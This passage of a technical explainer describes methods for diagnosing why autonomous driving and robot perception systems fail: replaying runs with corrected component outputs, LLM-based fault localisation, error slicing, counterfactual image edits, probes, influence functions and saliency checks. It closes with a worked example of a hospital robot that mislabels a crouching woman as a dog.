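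Comparing many logs can suggest a cause, but it may be the wrong one. *Causal Bayesian Networks for Data-driven Safety Analysis of Complex Systems* (Gansch, Putze and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with invented figures. In it, a perception system misses fewer objects when images are bright, but weather affects both the brightness and how well the system detects objects. Brightening every image raises the share of missed objects from 5.5 to 5.66 per cent, while shifting the images towards medium brightness lowers it to 5.39 per cent. To find this out from logs, an analyst needs a model of what influences what, or an experiment that changes the brightness but not the weather.

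### Replaying the run with one output corrected

Engineers can test whether one component caused a particular incident by replaying the recorded situation with that component's output corrected. They then check whether the violation still occurs.

Wan and colleagues built a tool that identifies which component caused a violation in simulated driving. They use the Uber crash in Tempe to show why it is needed. The log from that crash shows that the software predicted the wrong path for the pedestrian, but the log alone doesn't show whether the fault lay in the prediction component or in the wrong labels it received.

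The tool replaces the perception output with the true positions and types of all objects, which it takes from the simulator. It does the same for prediction and for localisation, which is the car's estimate of its own position. It replaces the control component by moving the simulated car exactly along the planned path. No perfect planner exists, so the tool tests the planner by correcting everything else. If the violation remains, the tool attributes it to the planner. Otherwise, it corrects one component at a time until the violation disappears.

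For components other than the planner, the tool then looks for the last output that could still have prevented the violation. It first corrects all outputs from the middle of the recording onwards. If that prevents the violation, the tool tries a later starting point, and if not, an earlier one. Each replay halves the range, so ten replays are enough for about 1,000 outputs. The timing of two runs never matches exactly, so the tool groups outputs by the car's position, speed and acceleration.

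Wan and colleagues report that the tool identified the right component and the right output for every real bug they tested. For faults they inserted themselves, it found the right output in more than 98 per cent of cases, within 20 minutes. All the tests took place in simulation.

For the hospital robot, the engineers change only the label, from "dog" to "person", and keep the measured positions. Replacing all of the perception output would also correct any errors in distance or tracking, so a safe result wouldn't show that the label mattered. Before changing the label, they run the replay unchanged several times. If the replayed robot doesn't pass the woman at about 0.8 metres, the replay isn't accurate enough for this test.

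| Result with the label corrected | Where to look |
|---|---|
| The robot keeps 2.1 metres away. | The label was a cause. |
| It passes at 0.8 metres, and the rule check required only 0.5 metres for a person. | The rule or its settings |
| It passes at 0.8 metres, although the rule check gave a margin of −1.2 metres. | The planner or its objective |
| It passes at 0.8 metres, although the planned path was 2.1 metres away. | The control component or the wheels |

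In the third case, the engineers can tell whether the planner or its objective was at fault by calculating the penalties for both paths. Suppose the objective assigns 30 points for coming too close to a person and 40 for the delay of a detour. The planner then correctly chose the path with the lower penalty, and the objective is wrong. If the objective instead assigns 100 points for coming too close, the detour had the lower penalty and the planner failed to find or choose it.

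Once the corrected robot steers away from its old path in a replay, the recorded images no longer show what its camera would see. The engineers can generate new images in a simulator, or bypass the vision system and give the planner a list of objects with the woman's recorded positions. If they use the list, they assume she would have moved the same way had the robot kept its distance, which is reasonable for someone tying a shoe but less so for someone stepping out of the robot's way.

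### When either of two faults would have been enough

Replay with one correction checks whether the violation would have happened without a particular fault, which lawyers call the "but for" test. The test fails when either of two faults would have been enough to cause the violation. This could happen if the vision system labelled the woman "dog" and someone had also entered 0.5 metres instead of 2.0 as the minimum distance from people.

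| Distance at which the robot passes | Setting for people: 0.5 m | Setting for people: 2.0 m |
|---|---|---|
| Label "dog" | 0.8 m | 0.8 m |
| Label "person" | 0.8 m | 2.1 m |

The robot stays away from the woman only if both the label and the distance setting for people are corrected. With only the label corrected, the robot uses the distance set for people, which is wrong. Correcting that setting alone has no effect, because the robot still uses the distance for dogs. By the "but for" test, then, neither fault caused the violation, since correcting either one alone would not have prevented it.

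If the setting belongs to the planner, the procedure used by Wan and colleagues would identify the planner as the cause here, because the violation remains when everything else is correct. The engineers would repair the setting, but the robot would still pass the next crouching person at 0.8 metres. If the two faults were in perception and localisation, the procedure would rule out the planner, test each component on its own and end without identifying any of them as the cause.

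An analyst can correct components in different combinations, look for the smallest set of corrections that prevents the violation, and treat each fault in that set as part of the cause. Five components have 31 possible combinations, which is manageable in a simulator. A hundred possible faults have far too many combinations to test, so the analyst must use the log to choose which faults to test together.

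A tool that stops at the first successful correction reports only one fault, even when two were necessary for the violation. If the robot also had a proximity sensor that should have stopped it at 2.0 metres but was switched off, either the right label or a working sensor would have prevented the violation, so both faults pass the "but for" test.

### How well HINT finds faulty code

HINT uses language models, not replay, to form and check hypotheses from the recording, the description of the simulated scene, the design documents and the source code. After choosing a component, it compares what the code should do with what it does. One language-model agent describes each task using only the documents, and another using only the code, so that neither description influences the other. Both descriptions cover the task's goal, the conditions under which it runs, its safety requirements and its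 assumptions. HINT then ranks pieces of code by how far the two descriptions differ and how well the evidence supports the difference.

Zheng and colleagues tested HINT on 72 faulty versions of Apollo. They inserted 63 of the faults, such as reversed conditions and missing safety checks, themselves. The other nine were real bugs from Apollo's history. They compared HINT with Claude Code, a coding agent from Anthropic, which received the failure record, the documents and the code. In the results below, a "class" is a unit of program code, not an object category.

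| Bugs for which the tool listed the faulty code | Claude Code, 9 real | HINT, 9 real | Claude Code, 63 inserted | HINT, 63 inserted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty class ranked first | 3 | 4 | 16 | 27 |
| Faulty class in the top five | 5 | 7 | 18 | 42 |
| Faulty function in the top ten | 5 | 7 | 16 | 51 |

HINT's main result, 77.8 per cent accuracy for the top five classes on real bugs, therefore means seven bugs out of nine. With so few, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 40 to 97 per cent, and a lead of two bugs over Claude Code could be chance. The lead on the inserted faults is more convincing. (Another part of the paper credits HINT with ranking the right class first for two of the real bugs, not four.)

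HINT identified the right component for eight of the nine real bugs. Without the step that turns the recording into a written description of the scene, it identified only three and ran out of time on half its attempts. The numbers in a log seem hard for a language model to use without a description of where the vehicles were.

None of the 72 faults was in perception. Zheng and colleagues explain that including perception faults would require reproducible failures with reliable annotations. HINT also assumes that one component is mainly responsible, so it may mislead when two faults are present. Its search for faulty code would not help with the woman labelled "dog" if the error comes from the model's learned parameters rather than the code.

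### Re-running the accident or reading the recording

ROCAS, Feng and colleagues' tool, can deal with a perception error because it also changes the surroundings. It rebuilds the accident in a simulator from recorded positions, then looks for the smallest change to the scene that prevents the accident. In one example, a car stopped suddenly in a roundabout. It stopped in the replay too, but not when the researchers removed a red truck ahead of it. The truck had triggered the stop because part of it resembled a red traffic light.

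ROCAS then compares the messages that components sent each other in the run with the truck to those in the run without it. It scores each pair of messages from 0 (identical) to 1 (completely different). Small differences occur even between identical runs, so it looks for a sudden rise in the score. It works backwards from the driving commands to the earliest connected component whose messages changed, allowing up to three seconds between one change and the next.

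Finally, it searches that component's settings for the smallest change that prevents the accident. The car must still drive the same way until shortly before the accident, because otherwise the tool could prevent any accident by leaving the car parked. In the roundabout, a neural network had estimated a probability of about 0.2 that the car should brake, and the software braked whenever this estimate was above 0.1. Raising this threshold to 0.5 prevented the stop, but raising the maximum speed did not.

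Feng and colleagues call the threshold a misconfiguration, which is debatable. A threshold of 0.5 would also make the car ignore a real red light that the network scored at 0.4. The network would still confuse red trucks with red lights, so retraining it might be the better repair. If changing something prevents an accident, the accident depended on it, but engineers still have to decide what to repair.

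The researchers tested ROCAS on 144 simulated accidents of 12 types. *DiaVio* (2024) describes another tool that uses a language model to diagnose safety violations in simulated tests. Seegers and colleagues point out that both tools need a scenario that someone can rerun, which a real incident doesn't automatically provide.

Their own system for Volvo's mining trucks uses the recording, the incident report and the code. Ordinary programs first select unusual signals and events, and a language model condenses them into a timeline. Up to five language-model analysts then work separately. One builds a tree of possible faults, another looks for alternative explanations, a third traces the code, and a fourth checks recent code changes. If the report includes a suggested cause, only the fifth analyst receives it and looks for evidence for and against it. The system merges similar explanations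 and ranks them, giving more weight to those that several analysts reached.

Seegers and colleagues tested the system on 12 past incidents with known repairs. In 10 of them, one of the system's top three explanations named a file that the repair had changed. A single agent with the same language model and tools managed this in 8. The system cost a median of $8.69 per incident, compared with $0.94 for the single agent. The difference of two incidents could be due to chance, but the extra cost is small compared with the cost of an engineer's time.

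One incident shows how the reporter's theory can mislead the analysis. A truck stopped at the edge of a ramp that represented a forbidden drop, but in some repeated runs it drove onto the ramp. The reporter noticed that the truck had briefly exceeded its speed limit and blamed the speed control. The single agent followed this theory in all three of its explanations. The actual cause was that the software searched for impassable terrain only when the truck was below a certain speed. The brief excess switched the search off, so the truck no longer detected the edge. An analyst that had not seen the reporter's theory worked this out, but the system ranked its explanation third.

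In another incident, the reporter's theory led to a correct explanation that no other analyst found. Investigators would have missed it if they had excluded such theories altogether.

A system that reads recordings can analyze real incidents, even those that nobody can rebuild in a simulator. But it can't test what the robot would do with a corrected label, so its result remains a hypothesis. Seegers and colleagues also warn that a cause can be missing from the timeline if it leaves no anomaly, for example when a value stays within its usual range. A steady "dog" label with a score of 0.9 would stay within that range.

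### Driving models without separate components

An end-to-end driving model uses one trained network to turn sensor data into a planned path. Zheng and colleagues exclude such models from HINT's scope because HINT needs separate components, each with its own records and code.

Some end-to-end models also report the objects they detect and the paths they predict for them. An analyst can log these outputs, but correcting them may not change the planned path, because the part of the network that plans it may use internal vectors instead of the reported label. In that case, changing "dog" to "person" in the report has no effect on the plan. The reported label could also be right while the planned path is wrong.

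Engineers can still change the network's input, as ROCAS did when it removed the truck. They could simulate the corridor with the woman crouching and again with her standing. If the robot passes her at 0.8 metres in the first run and 2.1 metres in the second, her posture was a cause. The test doesn't show whether the network classified her as an animal, failed to detect her or estimated her distance wrongly. To find that out, researchers have to examine the model itself, as the next section describes.

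In *CorrectAD*, Ma, Zhou and colleagues (2025) use a language model to diagnose such failures and then try to remove them by training. They draw the driving network's detections, predictions and planned path onto the video of a failure, and GPT-4o assigns the failure to a category and describes its cause. Their system uses this description to select similar scenes, generates new videos based on them and trains the driving network on those videos.

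The method corrected 62.5 per cent of the failures on nuScenes, a public collection of driving scenes, and 49.8 per cent on the researchers' own data. These figures cover only collisions. The diagnosis contributed to the result. On nuScenes, the original network had an average collision rate of 0.31 per cent, which did not change with generated videos alone but fell to 0.19 per cent when the diagnosis was added.

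This is good evidence that the descriptions help select useful training scenes, but not that they identify the right cause. A description that mentions rain and dense traffic will lead to more scenes with both, whether or not the rain contributed to the failure.

### How reliable are diagnoses written by language models?

*CorrectAD* defines a failure by whether the planned path comes too close to another road user or a barrier. Tyre grip plays no part in that calculation, so a slippery road cannot cause a failure. Yet the paper gives three explanations for one failure in the rain, the experts' reference answer and two by language models, and all three blame a slippery road. The rain could still have made the images harder to interpret. The explanation sounds plausible because slippery roads do cause accidents, and comparing the models' answers with the experts' wouldn't reveal the mistake.

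Experts also disagree about which explanations are right. Two Volvo engineers who knew the repairs rated the explanations for the 12 mining-truck incidents. The first accepted at least one of the top three explanations in nine cases, and the second did so in four. In three further cases, the system named a file or module that the repair had changed, but neither engineer accepted its explanation, so finding the right code is not enough to show that a diagnosis is correct.

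Using a language model as the judge doesn't solve this. Claude Sonnet 5, which had also written the explanations, accepted an explanation in the same nine cases as the more lenient engineer, but it gave the same score as that engineer to only 28 per cent of the explanations.

Agreement among several analysts is useful evidence. Eight of the nine highest-ranked explanations that an engineer accepted came from more than one analyst. But this evidence is weaker than it may seem, because all the analysts used the same language model and started from the same timeline, so they could easily share a mistake. The ranking is also a poor guide to how likely an explanation is to be right. Across all 36 explanations, the correlation between the system's scores and the engineers' ratings was only 0.02.

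HINT's results also depend on the language model it uses. Across four models, it ranked the faulty function in its top five for four to six of the nine real bugs. Newer models will probably do better, but a model that isn't given the camera images can't detect that the vision system mistook a woman for a dog.

Language models still help narrow the search. Each engineer rated the timeline as pointing to the right area or better in nine of the 12 truck incidents, including some in which neither accepted an explanation. Seegers and colleagues suggest building a simulated scenario from each explanation and checking whether the results support it.

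## How can analysts find out why the model made the error?

Replaying the corridor scene has shown that the hospital robot would have kept its distance if its vision model had labelled the crouching woman "person". The engineers now know which component to repair, but not how, because the repair depends on why the model mislabelled her. The training data may have contained too few crouching people, the model may associate something in the corridor with dogs, or the picture may have been too blurred.

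### Grouping errors into slices

One error could be a fluke, so analysts usually begin by running the model on a large labelled test set. They look for slices (subsets of the data that share a feature) with unusually high error rates. If the model labels 2 per cent of standing people as dogs but 20 per cent of crouching people, posture is probably involved.

When every picture comes with a record of posture, lighting and so on, finding slices is mostly a matter of counting. *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions* (2025) uses a program called SliceLine to rank slices by their errors and size. If another model generated the records, some of them will be wrong. Suppose an automatic tagger marks some people as crouching. Only 70 per cent of them really are, and so are 3 per cent of the people it leaves unmarked. With the error rates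 above, the analyst would measure:

marked as crouching: 0.70 × 20 + 0.30 × 2 = 14.6 per cent

not marked: 0.03 × 20 + 0.97 × 2 = 2.5 per cent

The effect of posture now looks smaller than it is. An analyst who has checked a sample of the tags by hand knows the 70 and 3 per cent figures and can solve the two equations for the true rates. The 2025 method applies a correction for noisy records and searches with both the measured and the corrected rates. It discards slices where the correction would divide by a number close to zero, which happens here if the tags are barely better than chance.

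Often nobody has recorded the feature that matters. *Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) presents a method that finds slices without such records and describes them in words. It uses the test pictures, their correct labels and the model's outputs. The method clusters pictures with similar CLIP vectors and similar errors, then, for each group, looks for a phrase whose CLIP vector lies close to it.

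The researchers tested Domino on 1,235 cases with known weak slices, using photographs, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity. Some slices were rare in the training data, some broke a correlation that held in the rest of the data, and some had many wrong labels. Domino recovered 36 per cent of the slices, while earlier methods recovered no more than 23 per cent. It produced the exact name of the slice in 35 per cent of the cases. Because Domino missed most of the slices, its failure to find any in a model is poor evidence that the model has none.

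*CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) uses a concept bottleneck model, which first estimates whether a picture shows each concept on a fixed list, such as "indoors" or "long tail", and then derives the label from those estimates. CB-SLICE takes the pictures that the model gets wrong, selects the concepts that affect the label most, and groups pictures with similar estimates for those concepts. In one test, most of the cats were indoors and most of the dogs outdoors, so the model was known to do poorly on outdoor cats and indoor dogs.

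| Method | Ten clearest pictures in the group that belong to the slice (%) | All pictures in the group that belong to the slice (%) |
|---|---|---|
| CB-SLICE | 91 | 86 |
| Domino | 86 | 40 |
| GEORGE, an earlier clustering method | 84 | 72 |
| K-means, plain clustering | 15 | 16 |

An analyst who looked at only the ten clearest pictures in Domino's groups would probably have spotted the problem. But most of the other pictures in those groups didn't belong to the slice, so an error rate calculated from the whole group would have been misleading. CB-SLICE's lead in the first column depends on how the researchers trained the concept model. When they used a different procedure, CB-SLICE scored 82 per cent and GEORGE 83.

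Recovery rates vary widely with the test. On Waterbirds, a collection of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds, Konforti and colleagues report scores of 53 to 72 per cent for Domino. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *GH-ESD*, report 100 per cent for Domino on the same collection, a figure taken from earlier work. Konforti and colleagues used different models and drew their test pictures from the training data, where few birds appear on the "wrong" background, so a slice-finding method has fewer examples of the error to work with.

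CB-SLICE can distinguish between two causes of error. In one slice, the model mistook land birds for water birds because it wrongly estimated their size as medium, and 94 per cent of the medium-sized birds in the data were water birds. The background couldn't be the whole explanation, since the model correctly classified about 80 per cent of land birds over water. In other slices, every important concept was correct but the label was still wrong, usually because that combination of concepts was rare in the training data. However, someone has to supply the list of concepts and train the concept model. If the robot uses an ordinary detector, the detector's errors may have different causes from the concept model's.

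Object detectors need a different approach, because a detector may find nine people in a picture and miss the tenth. Zhang and colleagues have a language model propose reasons for failure, such as a person partly hiding a bicycle, and add others based on descriptions of the pictures. They then ask a VLM whether each reason applies to each box, and use the softmax probability of "yes" against "no" as the strength of the match. Their method, GH-ESD, keeps a reason only if the detector makes more errors as the match gets stronger. It rejected "very distant cars", for example, because the errors showed no consistent trend.

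To test GH-ESD, three researchers defined 21 weak slices from the errors of four detectors, and annotators matched individual errors to them. On average, 7.3 of GH-ESD's ten best-matching boxes for each slice were correct, compared with 6.3 for HiBug2, the best earlier method. The researchers had replaced all errors outside these slices with correct answers, so a real set of errors would be harder to sort.

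Even a slice with the right members can have the wrong description. One of the 21 slices consisted of people inside cars whom the detectors had missed. GH-ESD got nine of its ten boxes right but described the slice as "out of focus person". Engineers who relied on that description might buy a sharper camera, although the detectors may have missed these people because the cars hid most of their bodies.

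### Changing one thing in the picture

The members of a slice usually share more than one feature. Crouching people are also smaller in the picture and closer to the floor, so analysts have to change one feature at a time to find out which one causes the error.

*Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) defines a score for such tests. The analyst adds the suspected cue to pictures that lack it and that the model doesn't assign to the class in question. The score is the share of pictures that then switch to that class. If adding a fur collar to 200 pictures of people makes the model label 30 of them "dog", the score is 0.15. The researchers used this score to check models they had deliberately trained to rely on a cue, such as a hospital tag on all X-rays of one class. They counted a model as dependent on the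 cue if its score was above 0.85, and as normal if it scored below 0.1 for every cue and class.

Editing an image can leave traces that also affect the model. Before moving the woman to a new background, the engineers should cut her out and paste her back into the original corridor. If this alone changes the label from "dog" to "person", the editing is enough to explain the change.

Analysts can test for a language prior by removing the picture. In *Failing to See or Failing to Know?*, Vo, Vazhentsev and colleagues (2026) replaced pictures with a plain white canvas and asked four VLMs the same questions. They dropped every question that any of the models still answered correctly. This step and a filter for easily guessed question types reduced the set from 10,700 questions to 6,979. If a VLM also answers "the man is leading the dog" when the canvas is blank, its answer to the real picture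 may depend little on what the picture shows.

For a role error, the analyst can keep the same participants and swap who does what to whom. Four pictures are enough for a first test: the man pulling from the left, the man pulling from the right, and the dog pulling from each side. A model that relies on expectation will answer "the man" every time, while one that relies on position might always name whoever is on the left. Both would get two of the four right, so the analyst has to look at the pattern of answers as well as the accuracy. If the task also involves a sentence, testing the picture and the sentence separately, as in ROLECUE, shows whether the model misread the words.

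### Reading the wrong answer

When a picture contains several similar things, the wrong answer may help show why the model made the error. Suppose a blue car is parked between a red one and a white one, and a VLM gives the wrong colour for it. *InstaBind-Lite* (Xu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) counts "red" as misbinding because another car in the row is red, and "green" as a hallucination because none of the cars is green.

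One study tested seven VLMs with 9,580 questions about 524 pictures, each showing at least one row of three to six things of the same kind. The five open models gave the colour or position of another thing in the row on 19.8 per cent of the questions, and the two commercial models did so on 7.6 per cent. Qwen3-VL-Plus had the highest accuracy, 81.5 per cent, but half of its wrong answers were of this type.

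Some of these matches will be coincidences. A model that misreads blue as red for any reason will appear to have copied the colour if a red car is nearby. For questions such as "Where is the red car?", any wrong position in the row belongs to another car, so even a random wrong guess counts as misbinding. Such questions make up less than a fifth of the total.

Xu and colleagues found that about 81 per cent of the copied answers came from an immediate neighbour, which they consider evidence against random guessing. It is, but the figure should be compared with the rate expected from random choice. Most rows had three objects, and in those a randomly chosen other object is an immediate neighbour two times out of three. Over all the rows, random choice would produce about 60 per cent if every object came up equally often.

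A better test is to remove the neighbouring objects. The researchers cropped each picture to the object they were asking about, with a small margin, and asked the model for the object's colour again.

| Answers that match something else in the row (%) | Whole picture | Cropped |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 34.3 | 15.2 |
| MiniCPM-V-2.6 | 21.8 | 11.2 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 20.6 | 15.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 14.6 | 12.7 |
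| InternVL3-8B | 13.6 | 13.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-Plus | 8.9 | 10.0 |
| Gemini-3.5-Flash | 7.2 | 9.0 |

The neighbours clearly mattered for LLaVA-1.5 and MiniCPM. For InternVL3, cropping made almost no difference, so much of its apparent misbinding may be ordinary misreading of colours. This isn't certain, because some crops still showed part of a neighbour, and cropping lowered the model's overall accuracy, which may have introduced new errors. The question also had to change, because "third from the left" doesn't apply to a picture of one car.

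The study covers only colours and positions. For an action such as pulling, the analyst could check whether the person the model mislabels as pulling is next to someone who really is pulling.

### Probing the internal states

A probe is a small classifier that takes a model's internal vectors and predicts something about the input or the answer the model will give. Vo and colleagues used probes to predict why a vision-language model would fail on questions that require both recognition and knowledge, such as where the moth in a photograph lives.

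The researchers first had to find the reason for each failure by testing the VLM's behaviour. They asked whether the picture showed a Pale Tussock Moth, then asked the same about three other species. To pass, the VLM had to answer yes to the right name and no to the other three, which random answers would achieve one time in 16. If it passed but gave the wrong habitat, they asked about the habitat again, this time naming the moth. A correct answer then meant that the VLM had the fact but hadn't retrieved it from the picture, while a wrong one meant that the fact was probably missing. The researchers also took pictures that the VLM recognised and added blur, noise and other damage until recognition failed.

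These tests form a tree, with a separate probe for each branch. Each probe's score is the area under its precision-recall curve, multiplied by 100, so a perfect probe scores 100. Random guessing scores roughly the percentage of cases that belong to the category.

| What the probe predicts | Best average score | Random guessing | Trained on one dataset, tested on another |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the VLM recognises the subject | 86.7 | 74.5 | 74.7 |
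| Whether damage to the picture or an unfamiliar subject prevented recognition | 97.0 | 31.4 | 84.9 |
| Whether the answer will be right | 62.7 | 29.6 | 51.9 |
| Whether the fact is missing or the VLM fails to retrieve it | 53.5 | 49.8 | 50.8 |

The figures for random guessing apply only to the column on their left. The probe may have scored 97.0 simply by learning to detect artificial damage, which was in every picture in the "damage" group and in none in the other group. In the last row, the probe was barely better than guessing.

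The vector at the last image token worked best for questions about recognition, and the vectors at the end of the prompt worked best for questions about the answer. The single layer with the strongest signal was usually around the eighth from the end, or about layer 29 of 36 in Qwen3-VL-8B. Combining vectors from four late layers worked better than using any one layer, so no one layer held all the information.

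Vo and colleagues then used the predictions to choose a remedy for each question, such as a repaired picture or a few relevant facts, which GPT-5 supplied. Accuracy rose by 31 to 39 percentage points. Much of the gain came from facts that the VLMs lacked, so it doesn't measure how often the diagnosis was right.

An analyst could train a similar probe to tell people from dogs. If it works on crouching people whom the model labels "dog", the vectors still contain information that distinguishes people from dogs. But the model may not use that information. To find out whether it does, researchers have to alter the vectors and see whether the answer changes, as they did with position IDs.

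### Tracing the error to training examples

If the cause lies in the training data, the analyst would like to know which examples to look at. Influence functions, which Koh and Liang applied to neural networks in 2017, estimate how a model's error on one test picture would change if a given example had been missing from training:

change in error ≈ (1/n) × g_test × H⁻¹ × g_train

Here n is the number of training examples. The gradients g_test and g_train describe how the error on each picture responds to small changes in the parameters, and H describes how the gradient of the average training error responds to the same changes. For a model with one parameter, suppose n is 1,000, g_test is 2, H is 4 and g_train is −6. The result is 2 × (1/4) × (−6) / 1,000 = −0.003. Leaving out this example would lower the error slightly, so it contributed to the mistake.

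In a real model, each gradient has one entry per parameter, and H has one row and one column per parameter. For the 428-million-parameter CLIP model in the section on training data, H would have about 180 quadrillion entries, so researchers have to approximate. TRAK, published by Park and colleagues in 2023, compresses each gradient to a much shorter vector by random projection and treats the trained model as roughly linear. They tested TRAK by retraining models on random subsets of the data and comparing the actual outputs with its predictions.

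Also in 2023, Grosse, Bae and colleagues applied influence functions to language models with up to 52 billion parameters, in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*. They found that a training text lost nearly all its influence if its key phrases came in the opposite order. The experiments used only text, but the finding would be relevant to role errors if it also holds for captions. Training on "a man behind a dog that is pulling him" might then do little to help a model with "a dog is pulling a man".

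Analysts still have to interpret a ranking of training examples. The top 50 might all be brown dogs on shiny floors, and the analyst has to decide whether the colour, the floor or neither caused the error. Adebayo and colleagues advise computing the ranking for a test picture that contains the suspected cue, which analysts can do only if they already suspect a particular cue.

### What heat maps can and cannot show

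A heat map is meant to highlight the parts of a picture that mattered most for the output. If the bright area covers the woman's sleeve, that doesn't by itself show that the model mistook the sleeve for fur.

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues tested whether heat maps depend on what the model has learned. They replaced a network's trained parameters with random ones, layer by layer. The network could then no longer recognise anything, so its heat maps should have changed completely. The maps from some methods, including Guided Backpropagation, hardly changed. They mainly traced the edges in the picture, which looks convincing because the edges belong to the object. Other methods, such as Grad-CAM, passed the test.

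A map that depends on the trained parameters can still fail to expose a spurious correlation. In their 2022 experiments, Adebayo and colleagues planted a tag, a striped pattern and a blurred background in training data as spurious cues. Heat maps could reveal the tag and the stripes if the analyst knew what to look for and used a picture that contained them, but they were less effective for the blur. An analyst who doesn't suspect a cue may only have pictures without it, and on those pictures the maps from affected and normal models were too similar to tell apart reliably. Some maps also highlighted a cue in models that didn't rely on it.

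The researchers then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model before, whether they would recommend using a dog-breed classifier. Some participants saw heat maps, while others saw influential training examples, scores for named concepts, or only the model's predictions. None of the explanations helped people who hadn't been told about possible spurious cues. Among people who had been told, only the concept scores helped, and only when the cue was visible.

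Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, argued that explanations of a model's decisions contain useful information, even if people can't see it. Using simple pictures of shapes, they trained 100 models that relied on a planted cue and 100 that didn't. They then trained a classifier to tell from an explanation which kind of model had produced it, and tested it on models it had not been trained on. The classifier was right 72 to 83 per cent of the time with heat maps, depending on the cue, 80 to 89 per cent with influential training examples, and 71 to 74 per cent with concept-based explanations. Guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time.

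Cardozo and colleagues also criticised how the earlier study measured similarity between heat maps. In their test, maps of pure noise scored 0.965 on one of its measures, while ideal maps scored 1.000. This weakens the numerical comparison of heat maps but not the experiment with 200 people. Cardozo and colleagues' classifier learned from explanations of 140 models whose dependence on the cue was known, which is information an engineer rarely has. A heat map that highlights the woman's sleeve is best treated as a suggestion of what to edit next.

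### A worked diagnosis

Suppose the woman in the corridor was wearing a brown fleece jacket. The figures in this example are invented.

The engineers first run the model on the 35 saved frames from the 3.5 seconds when the robot was too close. The model labels the woman "dog" in 33 of them, which rules out a momentary fault. The engineers then photograph a volunteer in the same jacket and posture, using a better camera and good lighting. The model labels him "dog" too, so the error can occur without blur or darkness. No dog appears in any of the original frames, so the model can't have transferred the label from a real dog next to her.

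Next, the analysts paste the woman into 20 other scenes and, as a control, back into the original corridor. The model labels her "dog" in the control and in 19 of the 20 other scenes, which rules out the corridor as the cause. The analysts then photograph 40 volunteers in two postures and two sets of clothes.

| Volunteers labelled "dog", out of 40 | Plain shirt | Brown fleece |
|---|---|---|
| Standing | 0 | 1 |
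| Crouching | 2 | 27 |

The model rarely fails unless crouching and the fleece are both present, so neither explains the error alone. The result also rules out anything peculiar to this woman as the cause.

To test whether the model loses the information that distinguishes people from dogs in its early layers, the engineers train a probe on vectors from just before the final classification layer, using other pictures of people and dogs. The probe correctly identifies 25 of the 27 mislabelled volunteers as people and makes few mistakes on brown dogs. In most cases, the vectors still contain the information needed to tell the volunteers from dogs, so a better camera or image encoder isn't the obvious repair.

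Finally, the engineers rank the training examples by their influence on the error. Twelve examples near the top are boxes labelled "dog" that surround owners crouching beside their pets. The engineers also search the training set and find only nine correctly labelled pictures of people crouching in fleece. The cause could be the 12 wrong labels, the shortage of correct examples, or both.

Only retraining on changed data can confirm whether the wrong labels or the shortage of crouching pictures caused the error. The engineers need at least four versions of the training set: the original, one with the 12 labels corrected, one with 300 added pictures of people crouching in fleece, and one with 300 added pictures of people standing. They should train several models on each version, because random starting values also affect the result. If correcting the labels removes most of the errors, the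 labels were a cause. If correcting them has little effect, and the crouching pictures help but the standing ones don't, the shortage is the better explanation. Adding the crouching pictures alone wouldn't distinguish between the two causes, since 300 correct examples could outweigh 12 wrong ones.

When analysts retrain a model to test whether its training data caused an error, they need to keep everything except the data the same. Zhang and colleagues retrained a detector to do better on bicycles partly hidden by people. Ordinary fine-tuning raised its average precision for bicycles from 27.2 to 28.6, and fine-tuning that gave more weight to the difficult cases raised it to 33.6. But the weighted version also used a learning rate five times as high, so some of the gain may have come from larger training steps.

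The engineers should also test the retrained models on new volunteers, because they based their diagnosis partly on the first 40. They should test the models on brown dogs too, in case the models now label them "person".
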